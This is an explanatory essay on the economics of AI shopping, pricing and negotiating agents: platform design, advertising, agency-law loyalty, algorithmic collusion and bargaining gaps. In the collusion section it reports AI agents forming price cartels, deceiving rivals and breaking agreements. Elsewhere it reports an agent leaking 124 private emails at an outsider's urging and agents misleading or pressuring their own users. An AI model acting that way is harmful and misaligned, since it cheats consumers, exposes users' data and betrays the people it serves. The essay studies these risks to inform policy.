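Suppose a shopper would get $600 of value from machine A, $450 from B and $400 from C, but while she is focusing on price, a dollar of extra quality feels like 60 cents. Without an AI assistant, she sees A at $180 and C at $70. A's extra $200 of quality feels like $120, which is more than the extra $110 it costs, so she buys A and is $420 better off. The platform then adds an assistant, and competition lowers the prices to $165 for A, $70 for B and $60 for C. The assistant correctly shows her A, which would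 leave her $435 better off, and B, which would leave her $380 better off. A's extra $150 of quality now feels like $90, which is less than the extra $95 it costs, so she buys B. She is $40 worse off than without the assistant, even though she could have bought A for less than before.

Guo and colleagues call this the alignment paradox. It depends on the assistant ranking products one at a time. A better assistant could choose the pair with her reaction in mind, and in this example could help her by showing A next to C. Some shoppers may also lose even when shoppers as a group gain. When the platform hosts A and C, the assistant always raises shoppers' total surplus, the value they get minus what they pay.

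An agent avoids the paradox by making the comparison itself, but sellers change their prices in response. Shoppers who focus on price force sellers to keep prices low. An agent that gives quality its full weight reduces that pressure, so the seller of the best product may be able to charge more.

Without AI, the platform prefers to host A and C, because products that differ more in quality compete less on price. With AI, shoppers can reach all three products whichever ones the platform hosts, so it hosts A and B, which bring in the most revenue. In every case where Guo and colleagues can solve for prices under all designs, the platform does at least as well with an agent as with an assistant.

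The platform's best choice can leave shoppers worse off than having no AI. Suppose the products have qualities of 5, 1.8 and 1, shoppers value each unit of quality at amounts spread evenly between $0 and $100, and a shopper focusing on price gives quality 70 per cent of its proper weight. Under the formulas, A's price is $147 without AI and $170 with an agent. A platform that charges a 10 per cent commission then earns $9.55 per shopper instead of $8.14, while the average shopper's surplus falls from about $121 to $117. If B were good enough, shoppers would gain from the agent, because access to B would be worth more to them than the higher price of A costs them.

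The model leaves out production costs and assumes the AI reads preferences perfectly. Real agents make mistakes, and real platforms could bias the ranking. But the paradox and the higher prices don't depend on dishonesty, so a rule against steering would not prevent them.

### Advertising, subscriptions and shops' own agents

OpenAI, the largest provider, now has a substantial advertising business. More than 100,000 advertisers had advertised on ChatGPT by October 2026, about eight months after it began showing ads, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Ads were available in 89 countries, and the service had more than 1.2 billion weekly users. An auction selects the ads, and a language model uses several turns of conversation to work out what the user wants (Osmundson 2026, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*).

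OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion in August and presented advertising as a way to keep a free version available. After the Cyber Monday sales at the end of November, the rate was $3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). It is unclear whether revenue will continue at that rate after the holidays. OpenAI expected total revenue of about $35 billion for 2026, so most of its income still comes from other sources.

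OpenAI has said that ads appear separately from ChatGPT's answers and don't influence them. If so, they are closer to the placement test with books, which barely changed what people chose, than to the persuasion test. That separation is harder to maintain for an agent that buys things, because a household that never looks at a results page won't see an ad beside it. A seller that wants to influence the purchase has to influence the agent's choice.

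Other providers have made a selling point of not running ads. Perplexity began testing ads in 2024 but had backed away from them by early 2026 because it worried they would make users doubt its answers. In February 2026 Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of ads and its answers free of product placement.

Retailers that run shopping agents have a more direct interest in what people buy. Amazon's Alexa for Shopping compares products, fills carts and makes routine purchases. Its Buy for Me feature also buys from other shops' websites, and Guo and colleagues report that Amazon's wider programme for such shops covers more than 100 million products from over 400,000 merchants. This may give shoppers more choice, but the agent may still favour Amazon's own sales over those of other shops.

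The market for loyal agents, such as the ad-free ones, may be small even if customers are fully informed, as the washing-machine example shows. A household that buys one such item a month loses $48 a year through steering, while its provider collects $72 in commissions. A loyal provider would have to charge $72 more to earn the same income, but its service would be worth only $48 more to the household. The household would be better off with the disloyal agent and the lower fee. If the commission were $3 instead of $6, a loyal provider would have to charge only $36 more a year, and the household would benefit from paying it, provided it could tell that the agent was loyal.

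If sellers raise their prices to cover the commissions they pay to agents' providers, they will probably raise them for everyone. Customers with loyal agents may then help pay for the commissions that go to providers of disloyal ones, which makes a loyal agent a worse deal than it looks.

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) cites an April 2026 report that only 2 per cent of households had a subscription to a generative AI service, compared with 25 per cent for streaming. A subscription doesn't guarantee loyalty, because a provider can charge $20 a month and still take commissions from sellers. Customers can easily check the ad-free promises by looking for visible ads, but nobody outside the company can easily check whether a recommendation favours a business partner. These promises show that some providers expect customers to value the absence of ads, but they are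 rather weak evidence that customers can buy loyalty.

Free users have the least protection. An income of $3 billion a year from 1.2 billion weekly users is $2.50 per user, or about 21 cents a month. At the interest rate used in the earlier examples, that income is worth about $21 today. A provider that risked losing only this $21 would accept a $6 commission unless steering had at least a 29 per cent chance of driving the user away. In the book experiment, fewer than 29 per cent of participants even noticed the bias when the chatbot was openly persuasive. The calculation is crude because frequent shoppers are worth more to advertisers and some free users will later subscribe. It also leaves out the risk that a scandal could drive away millions of users at once.

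### A duty of loyalty

The law can forbid conflicts of interest that customers can't see. In the United States, agency law requires a human agent to act solely for the principal. The agent must not take undisclosed commissions and may serve several principals only if all of them give informed consent. An agent who breaks these rules may have to hand over the profit, even if the principal would have trouble proving a loss.

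Desai and Riedl think these rules should guide how companies build AI agents. They use agency law as a list of harms to avoid by technical means, and they don't want courts to treat software as a human agent. Controls on an agent's connections to other software can limit what it is able to do, and explanations of its actions can help users prevent or reverse mistakes. But they find that computer scientists have largely overlooked loyalty and conflicts of interest, and argue that both should become part of value alignment, the training that teaches a model which behaviour is acceptable. A shopping agent trained this way would treat a seller's commission as a conflict to avoid or disclose.

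Cheong and colleagues doubt that an AI agent can be loyal in the legal sense. Agency law assumes one principal and one agent, but one company may train an AI agent's underlying model, a second may run it and a third may build the product. Each can add instructions that the user never sees. Outsiders can also influence the agent by hiding instructions in a web page or email. In one case the paper describes, an agent with nothing to gain disclosed 124 emails, some containing bank details and medical records, because someone who was not its owner said the matter was urgent.

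Undivided loyalty could also be dangerous. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of the paper, points out that an agent devoted entirely to its user would carry out harmful or illegal orders. Some of the divided loyalty in today's agents exists to prevent that. The paper also warns that providers can use their terms of service to limit what users can claim. For example, a household might agree to hidden commissions by clicking a button.

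These are good reasons not to expect complete loyalty from software, but they are weaker objections to a rule about commissions. Even when many companies shape an agent, an investigator can check their accounts to see which received a commission, without working out why the model chose machine B. From 2012, for example, Britain barred financial advisers from taking commissions for recommending investments such as pensions, though not for mortgages or insurance. Inderst and Ottaviani would add that such a ban can leave low-cost sellers with fewer customers than they ought to have.

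Requiring the provider to pass every commission on to its customer might avoid that cost. If the household received the $6, machine B would leave it $52 better off and machine A $50, so a loyal agent would now choose B. The provider would have to rely on its fees for income, and Seller B could achieve the same result by cutting its price by $6.

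## How pricing agents compete or collude

A pricing agent can serve a retailer perfectly while the retailer's customers do badly. The retailer wants the agent to earn as much profit as possible. Two rival retailers both earn more if neither undercuts the other, so their agents may learn to keep prices high without anyone telling them to. Economists call it collusion when sellers keep prices above the competitive level, with or without an explicit agreement.

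### When undercutting pays

Suppose two shops sell the same washing machine, which costs each of them $400. Shoppers buy 100 machines a month at any price up to $500, all from the cheaper shop, or half from each if the prices are equal. If the shops compete only once, each gains by slightly undercutting the other, and the price falls to about $400. This is Bertrand competition, and its Nash equilibrium is the competitive outcome.

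Now let the shops meet every month. If both charge $500, each earns $5,000 a month. A shop that cuts its price to $499 sells all 100 machines and earns almost $10,000, but only until its rival responds. Assume the rival then charges $400 for good, so that neither shop earns anything again. Let π be the shops' combined monthly profit at the high price, and δ once more the value today of a dollar that arrives next month. Keeping the price high pays if

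(π/2) / (1 − δ) ≥ π, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2

With n equal sellers, each gets π/n and the threshold rises to 1 − 1/n, which is two-thirds for three sellers and nine-tenths for ten. If δ is 0.99, as in the earlier examples, up to a hundred shops could keep the price at $500. The fear of losing future profit can keep a shop from undercutting its rivals, just as it keeps a provider honest with its customers.

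The condition shows that high prices can last, but it doesn't show that shops will ever reach them. Every price between $400 and $500 passes the same test, and so does the competitive price. Shops that can't talk to each other have to settle on one price and on what happens after a cut. Researchers have therefore turned to experiments, and many of them report a profit-gain index:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

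The index is 0 at the competitive outcome and 1 if the sellers do as well as a monopolist would. In the example, two shops that each earned $3,000 a month would score 0.6.

### Slow learners and petrol stations

The best-known early experiment used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let such algorithms set prices against each other in a simulated market. Each algorithm keeps a table of the long-run profit it expects from every possible price, given the prices it has recently seen. After each round it revises one entry:

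new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next round)

When α is small, each result changes the estimates only slightly. The algorithm usually picks the price with the highest estimate, but it sometimes tries another at random.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each set of conditions. The algorithms typically ended with prices somewhat below the monopoly level and well above the competitive one. When one cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to their earlier prices. Collusion weakened as the number of sellers increased but remained substantial with three or four.

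The pricing agents took hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, although prices began to rise much earlier. For 300,000 rounds, a shop that changed its price once a day would need more than 800 years, and one that changed it every minute would need about seven months.

Evidence from real markets comes mainly from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. A station's business performance may also influence whether it adopts the software. To isolate the software's effect, they used adoption decisions at the brands' headquarters to predict adoption at individual stations.

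In an earlier working paper, Assad and her co-authors estimated that adopting the software raised margins by 9 per cent, but only at stations with a local competitor. In places with exactly two stations, margins didn't change if one adopted it and rose by 28 per cent if both did. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, a 28 per cent rise would add about €1.12 to a 50-litre fill. Lower costs or better demand predictions alone can't easily explain this pattern, since they would have raised margins at stations without competitors too. But nobody outside the companies saw the software at work, so researchers can't tell from the data whether it was punishing price cuts.

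### Language models that fear price wars

A language model needs no long training period before it can set prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave two simulated firms agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each agent set a price in each of 300 periods. It received both firms' prices for the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they didn't mention collusion or reveal that the rival was software. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

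The researchers ran 21 simulations with each of two sets of instructions. In the first set, they stressed that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability. In the second, they mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually leads to more sales. With costs scaled to $1, the competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price was $1.92. Agents given the first set earned close to monopoly profits and sometimes charged more than the monopoly price. Agents given the second set charged $1.69 on average and had a profit-gain index of about 0.55.

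Fish and colleagues tested whether agents kept prices high to avoid a price war. They rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, taken from another run. This raised the agent's next price by about 4 cents on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount.

The agents also responded to each other's price cuts, but only mildly. In runs with the profit-focused instructions, the researchers estimate that a lasting 10-cent cut by one firm would lead the other to settle about 2 cents lower. Such a small response does little to deter cuts. Under the experiment's demand formula, two firms charging $1.80 earn $32.70 each. A firm that cuts to $1.70 earns $35.50 at first and still earns $34.50 once its rival has settled at $1.78. Larger cuts might have provoked a harsher response, since the estimates are averages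 over ordinary price changes. Even so, the agents seem to have avoided price wars that their rivals were unlikely to fight.

Calvano and colleagues count high prices as collusion only if rewards and punishments make them worth keeping. Otherwise the agents are failing to maximise profit, and a seller could earn more with an agent more willing to undercut. When Fish and colleagues gave two competing firms' agents different instructions, the firm whose agent considered undercutting earned more, though both firms still charged more than the competitive price.

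In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit-focused instructions. The average price was $1.79 and the index was 0.43. The newer model earned its users less than GPT-4 had with the same instructions, but it was still far from competing fully.

### The same model in a different set-up

A seller also decides what its agent sees and how often the agent acts. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) that these choices can matter as much as the agent's instructions. They studied identical products, for which every shopper goes to the cheapest seller, as in the washing-machine example.

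In one set-up, each agent saw the full list of past prices, including its rival's, and set a new price every period. Prices stayed high when two such agents sold against each other, and consumers kept only 15 per cent of the gains from trade. In the other set-up, each agent saw a summary of its own results but not its rival's prices. Every 25 or 50 periods, it assigned a probability to each possible price, and a program drew the actual prices from those probabilities. Two agents of this kind soon competed, and consumers kept 95 per cent of the gains.

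The researchers tested the changes one at a time in a market like Fish's to find out which mattered. Hiding the rival's price and summarising the history each roughly halved the index of how far prices exceeded the competitive level. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price made no difference. Each variation had only five runs, and some results varied widely.

Hiding rivals' prices from pricing agents doesn't reliably protect shoppers. Bichler and colleagues paired a fully informed agent with one that could not see its rival's price, both using Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The second agent learned from its own sales that high prices still worked. It raised its price after the first agent did, and took 71 per cent of the profit by staying just below the first agent's price. When both agents could see each other's prices, they settled almost at the monopoly price. Each setup was run only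 once, so the results don't show how often this happens.

Most conventional algorithms did compete in this market. Bichler and colleagues matched seven of them in every combination, and 20 of the 21 markets without an algorithm called UCB reached competitive prices within ten million rounds. Automated pricing therefore need not produce high prices. This doesn't contradict the result of Calvano and colleagues, because the seven algorithms did not include Q-learning and the products in their study differed from one another.

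### Agents that can send email

In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation run by the AI testing company Andon Labs, agents manage separate vending machines at the same location for a simulated year. They can email one another, trade goods and send money, so they can propose a cartel directly.

Early in 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel while competing against Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, according to Inc. It told one rival that it was already coordinating with GPT-5.2. Later Claude models have not improved steadily. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported in May that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, though less than earlier models. The next model, Claude Fable 5, was the only one to start price collusion when it faced Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* also reports that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon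 Labs' other business simulations.

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 competed to sell drinks that each bought for $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece, 2026, quoting TechCrunch). Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed.

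If the three machines share 300 sales a day equally at the agreed price, each earns $65 a day. A machine that undercut the others at $2.14 could take all 300 sales and earn $192. If its rivals punished it the next day and forever after, Sol would need a δ of at least about two-thirds to keep to the agreed price. But the simulation has a last day, when cheating can no longer be punished. Fully rational sellers would foresee this and cheat the day before, then the day before that, until no cartel could start, but the models formed cartels anyway.

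A few dramatic runs are weak evidence of how often such cartels would appear in business. In an earlier round, Andon Labs had told the models to do whatever it took to maximise their bank balance, an instruction few retailers would give. Still, nobody had told the models to collude, and rivals from different companies reached agreements.

### Three possible causes

Better agents should make the problem worse if punishment is what keeps prices high, because they will be better at spotting price cuts and making threats, but they might solve it if the cause is too little exploration. Hadfield and Koh describe research suggesting that learning algorithms discard some strategies too soon. Suppose an algorithm tries a price of $450 in a month when its rival happens to charge $440. It sells nothing, records $450 as a bad price and rarely tries it again. If both algorithms have rejected the lower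 prices this way, they will stay at $500, even though either could gain by cutting its price.

The evidence on language models is mixed. GPT-4's weak punishments and GPT-5.2's lower prices fit the second explanation better. A contest run by Bichler and colleagues does too. They set a language model against a conventional algorithm that used the model's prices to calculate what every alternative price would have earned. The algorithm kept its price one or two steps below the model's high price and took 71 per cent of the profit. After about 200 periods the model stopped holding its price high, and both prices fell. But Fable 5 is stronger than most of the models it competed against, and it was the most inclined to form cartels.

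A shared model could also help sellers collude, because copies tend to make the same decision at the same time. Let r be the chance that when one shop's agent decides to undercut, the other shop's agent does so in the same month. The undercutter then gets the whole market with probability 1 − r and only half of it with probability r. If a price war follows either way, the condition for keeping prices high becomes

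δ ≥ (1 − r) / (2 − r)

The threshold is still one half when r is zero, but it falls to one third when r is 0.5 and to zero when the copies always act alike. Since three providers supply most agents, rival shops will often use the same model.

A provider that supplies pricing agents to competing shops might want the agents to keep prices high together, because the shops would find such agents appealing. Hadfield and Koh call this possibility "backdoor collusion". The provider would only have to design an agent that does well against copies of itself, and would not need to pass messages between the shops.

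### What makes collusion fall apart

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier experiments made collusion look too easy by using near-identical agents. They simulated a market with agents running on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, and varied how patient the agents were. They told patient agents to maximise profit over a long period and short-sighted agents to maximise it over a short one.

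| Competing agents | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning algorithm that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller version of the model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
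| Five patient agents | 3% |

The drop from 22 to 7 per cent when sellers have unequal data fits the theory of collusion, since a seller can't punish a price cut it can't see. Q-learning algorithms don't seem to recognise the signals in language models' prices. A difference in model size had little effect, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed.

Adding sellers increased competition only from the fourth seller onwards, and even that may depend on the set-up. In a single run by Bichler and colleagues, four fully informed agents charged the highest allowed price from period 74 to the end. In another run, three agents repeatedly undercut one another and then raised prices again.

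Instructions are also an unreliable remedy for collusion. Keppo and colleagues lowered prices by making agents short-sighted, and GPT-5-mini responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion. But when Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 agents that profit now is always better than profit later, the average price fell only from $1.689 to $1.685. The agents' plans also became 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars, perhaps because the instructions had prompted reasoning about the future.

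A seller has little reason to give such instructions unless they raise its own profit, but it may have a reason to undercut its rivals. Bichler and colleagues tested agents that received only summaries against four conventional learning algorithms. The agents earned 71 to 72 per cent of the industry's profit over 2,000 periods, mostly by charging less. Shops that adopt agents to beat slower rivals could therefore bring prices down for a while, but collusion may become a problem later, once every shop has an agent.

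### Can buyers' agents push back?

Shoppers' agents search widely and cheaply, which ought to make undercutting more attractive. In the simplest model the extra searching doesn't break collusion at all. Suppose a share h of shoppers have agents that find the lowest price, while the rest split evenly between the two shops without comparing. At the $500 price each shop earns π/2. A shop that undercuts also wins the other shop's searching customers, so it earns (1 + h)π/2 that month. In the price war that follows, each shop can still count on its own non-searching customers, and in equilibrium it earns (1 − h)π/2. Collusion holds if

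(π/2) / (1 − δ) ≥ (1 + h)π/2 + [δ / (1 − δ)] × (1 − h)π/2

The h cancels out, so the condition is again δ ≥ 1/2. More searching raises the reward for a price cut, but it makes the price war worse by just as much. More searching does lower prices when shops are already competing.

Buyers' agents could do more to break the cartel by hiding price cuts. If an agent negotiates a private discount with one shop and the other doesn't discover it for T months, the shop that cut its price gets the whole market for that long, and the cartel can hold only if δ^T ≥ 1/2. At a δ of 0.99, a discount would have to stay secret for 69 months to break the cartel. But if new models make this washing machine obsolete so quickly that δ is effectively 0.9, seven months are enough.

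They could also reward the first shop to cut its price by continuing to buy from it. Suppose all the agents stay with that shop unless the other is more than $40 cheaper. Even if the rival then sells at cost, the first shop can charge $440 and earn $4,000 a month. The δ needed to sustain collusion rises from one half to five-sixths. If the agents instead tolerate a $50 gap, the shop earns $5,000 a month after the price war starts, as much as it did in the cartel, so no δ below 1 can sustain collusion.

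But each household would rather have an agent that buys at $400 and leaves the others to reward the price-cutter. A provider with millions of users could maintain the policy, so concentration among providers might help. The provider would have to accept slightly worse purchases today for lower prices later. Hadfield and Koh cite a related model by Ichihashi and Smolin, in which an AI adviser slants its recommendations to push a monopolist's price down.

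Real shopping agents would first have to become reliable at finding the lowest price. In Allouah and colleagues' mock shop, agents sometimes missed the cheapest of several identical products. When agents miss price cuts, sellers gain less from them and have less reason to make them.

### When nobody agreed to anything

Competition law has traditionally depended on finding an agreement. In *AI and collusion* (March 2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) explained how far that approach reaches, using four scenarios from legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke.

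Competition law plainly applies when rivals agree on prices and use software to carry out the agreement. In 2016 the CMA found that two online poster sellers had done this on Amazon. Rivals may also break the law without speaking to each other if they exchange confidential information through a common pricing tool, and the tool's supplier can be liable as well.

In the third scenario, algorithms react so predictably that rivals learn not to undercut them. In the fourth, advanced AI systems learn to coordinate by themselves. The prohibition on anti-competitive agreements covers predictable algorithms only if the conduct amounts to an agreement or a "concerted practice", a looser form of coordination. Two shops that each bought a pricing agent in good faith, as in Fish's experiment, might have engaged in neither. The CMA can still open a market investigation, which lets it impose remedies without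 proving that firms had reached any understanding. These remedies change how the market works from then on, but don't punish firms for what shoppers have already overpaid.

The cases so far concern shared information. In March, the CMA announced an investigation into Hilton, IHG, Marriott and the data company CoStar. The hotel chains allegedly shared sensitive information through a CoStar tool, according to TLT's *CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law*. The CMA had not yet decided whether there was enough evidence for formal charges, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. In the United States, the Justice Department's case against RealPage, which supplies software for setting rents, also targeted data sharing. As of mid-2026, the European Commission had several investigations under way but had made no infringement decisions in this area, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood.

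Emails like Sol's would give an investigator something close to a written agreement. Prices alone are much weaker evidence, because shops with the same costs often charge similar amounts without colluding. A shop owner may also not know whether their own pricing agent is colluding. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into a cartel, it answered no, but agents built on the same family of models had kept prices high in their experiment.

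The CMA advises firms to test how their pricing models respond to different wording and to include explicit instructions against collusion. Bichler and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including the information the agent receives, how often it acts and which rivals it faces. They also want rules requiring firms to log the model version, the instructions, the agent's inputs and memory, the prices it recommended and any changes people made to those prices.

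## What happens when some people have better agents than others

When AI agents negotiate used car prices, rents, salaries and supply contracts, the terms may depend on whose agent negotiates better. Even if every item goes to whoever values it most, most of the gains can still go to the people with the strongest agents. Candelon, Andres and Manchon (2026) observe in *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* that public debate has focused on how much value AI will add and far less on who gets it.

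### Dividing a surplus

Suppose the household buys its washing machine second-hand. The owner would accept as little as $200 and the household would pay up to $300, so a sale creates a surplus of $100. Every price in between is equally efficient, because the household gets the machine at any of them. At $250 each side gains $50, while at $280 the owner gains $80 and the household gains $20.

In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein showed how patience determines the split when two sides take turns making offers. Let δ_B be the fraction of a deal's value that the buyer keeps if agreement comes one round later, and δ_S the same for the seller. The buyer has to offer the seller only as much as the seller could get by refusing and making the next offer, and the seller reasons the same way. If x is the buyer's share when the buyer offers first, and y is the seller's share when the seller does, then

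1 − x = δ_S y and 1 − y = δ_B x

Solving for x gives

x = (1 − δ_S) / (1 − δ_B δ_S)

If both sides have a δ of 0.9, a household that offers first gets 53 per cent of the surplus and pays $247. If only its own δ falls to 0.8, it gets 36 per cent and pays $264. The two sides agree at once in both cases, and the total gain stays at $100. Real agents may also be good at bluffing or at guessing the other side's limit, but these skills mostly move the price within the same range.

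The extra $17 is unfair if fairness requires that terms not depend on how good an agent someone can afford. The household still gains $36 from the purchase. A weak agent reduces its principal's gain, but the principal ends up with no gain or a loss only if the agent misses good deals or accepts bad ones.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested unequal agents by having them trade real belongings. In December 2025, 69 volunteers from the company's San Francisco office each received a $100 budget. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. Each person then got an agent with instructions based on the interview. For a week the agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the office chat system without consulting anyone.

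Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants learned only at the end that some agents had been weaker and that the real market was one of the all-Opus ones. Agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to swap the goods.

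| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received as a seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid as a buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 points higher | 0.378 |

The choice of model had a sizeable effect on price, given that the average item sold for $20.05 and the median for $12. In one case an Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

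The estimates imply that replacing Haiku with Opus for both buyer and seller would raise the price by only 23 cents, because the two price effects nearly cancel. But a seller with Opus facing a buyer with Haiku would get $5.13 more than a seller with Haiku facing a buyer with Opus, a difference of about a quarter of the average price. The weaker agents don't seem to have reduced trade much. The other three markets averaged 199 deals, slightly more than the real one, although one of the three, like the real one, used only Opus.

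Participants mostly failed to notice the difference. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Seventeen preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. A split at least that uneven would occur about one time in three if people had no real preference, so they may have been indifferent or may have moderately preferred Opus. If customers can't tell that others are getting better prices, a provider risks little by giving them a worse agent, as the reputation condition predicts.

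Telling an agent to bargain hard had no clear effect. Sellers who gave this instruction got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices, the difference shrank to about $1 and was not statistically significant. Buyers who told their agents to bargain hard did not pay less.

The participants were a small group of colleagues who volunteered, all the agents came from one company, and nobody had set up an agent to trick the others. The price estimates cover only completed sales, so they may overstate Opus's advantage if Opus was better at finding good opportunities. Businesses with real money at stake would probably push a weak agent harder than these colleagues did.

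### The model or the instructions

Instructions mattered far more in another experiment. For *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for agents that would negotiate over a used Toyota. The seller could otherwise trade it in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so the agents had $4,000 to divide. Participants earned more if their agents did better. Numerical summaries of the instructions explained 63 per cent of the variation in outcomes, while better AI models made little difference. The writers' own characteristics, such as gender and personality, explained about 17 per cent, even though the agents had no information about these characteristics.

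In Project Deal, Anthropic compared only people who asked for aggressive bargaining with those who didn't, whereas Imas and colleagues looked at every difference between instructions. Participants in the study by Imas and colleagues also wrote and tested their own instructions. Anthropic prepared its participants' instructions from a standard interview, which probably evened out differences in how well people could explain what they wanted. Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency" and expect it to become a new source of inequality.

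Studies that vary the model find that it also affects the deal. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over electronics, vehicles and property. Against a strong seller, DeepSeek-R1, weak buyers paid 1 to 2 per cent more than a strong buyer did, or up to $400 more on a $20,000 car. Against a strong buyer, weak sellers received 7 to 14 per cent less than a strong seller did. The same agents also bargained less hard for users with larger budgets, so a rich user could pay more. Gaps remain among newer models. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a simulated year of running an online business, Claude Opus 4.7 kept 81 per cent of the bargaining range when buying from suppliers and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 kept 60 per cent. Accepting every opening quote would have kept 50 per cent.

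Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, most clearly distinguish how much the two sides gain in total from how they split it. They ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts, in which the buyer knew more about demand than the seller. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 earned an average of $931 when selling to the smaller GPT-5-mini, which earned $680 when the roles were reversed. Before any cost of delay, the mixed pairs captured about as much of the possible gain from trade as pairs of identical models, so the stronger model mainly took a larger share.

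A model's general ability predicted its share of the surplus less well when the two agents came from different companies. Against the other companies' best models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 48 per cent of the surplus as a seller, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27 per cent. How patient each agent was instructed to be accounted for 90 per cent of the variation that the experiment's conditions explained, compared with 8 per cent for the models' ability. But all these conditions together explained only about 15 per cent of the total variation, so individual negotiations remained unpredictable.

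Whether the model or the instructions matter more depends largely on how much each varies in the study. Liang and Xu used patience levels from 0.4 to 0.9, a large difference in how willing an agent is to wait. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) made a much smaller change, rewriting one agent's appeal for a share of another's money, and the outcomes stayed the same.

A principal can also help a weak agent during the negotiation. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, found that agents with a user to consult earned 13.7 per cent more on average. A user who replied only with phrases like "I'll leave it to you" brought no gain. Haiku 4.5 gained 19.0 per cent from a helpful user, while the newer Claude Sonnet 5 gained a statistically insignificant 1.7 per cent. People with time to supervise a cheaper agent might thus make up for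 its weakness. But another AI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the users, and it may have given better answers than most people would. Agents also misled or pressured their own users in 14.3 per cent of the games.

### A contest in toughness

Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain by being unable to compromise. If the household's agent cannot pay more than $220 for the second-hand machine, and the owner knows this, the owner does best to accept $220. People have long hired tough negotiators for this reason, but they can only choose among the temperaments of the negotiators available. Hadfield and Koh note that AI agents largely remove this limit. They describe a "preference selection game" in which people first choose their agents' aims and the agents then bargain.

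Suppose every sale creates $100 of surplus and each principal chooses a flexible or a tough agent. Two flexible agents always agree and split the $100 evenly. A tough agent gets $70 from a flexible one. Two tough agents agree only 70 per cent of the time, and split the $100 evenly when they do. The table shows what a principal earns on average.

| Principal's choice | Other side is flexible | Other side is tough |
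|---|---|---|
| Flexible agent | $50 | $30 |
| Tough agent | $70 | $35 |

The tough agent earns more whatever the other side does, so everyone chooses one. Each principal then averages $35 instead of $50, because 30 per cent of the possible surplus is lost in failed negotiations.

When two tough agents agree less than 60 per cent of the time, a principal facing a tough agent does better with a flexible one, so not every principal will choose a tough agent. If two tough agents never agreed, only 40 per cent of principals would choose one in equilibrium, and principals would average $42. That is more than they average when tough agents agree 70 per cent of the time, because the certainty of failure between two tough agents deters most principals from choosing one.

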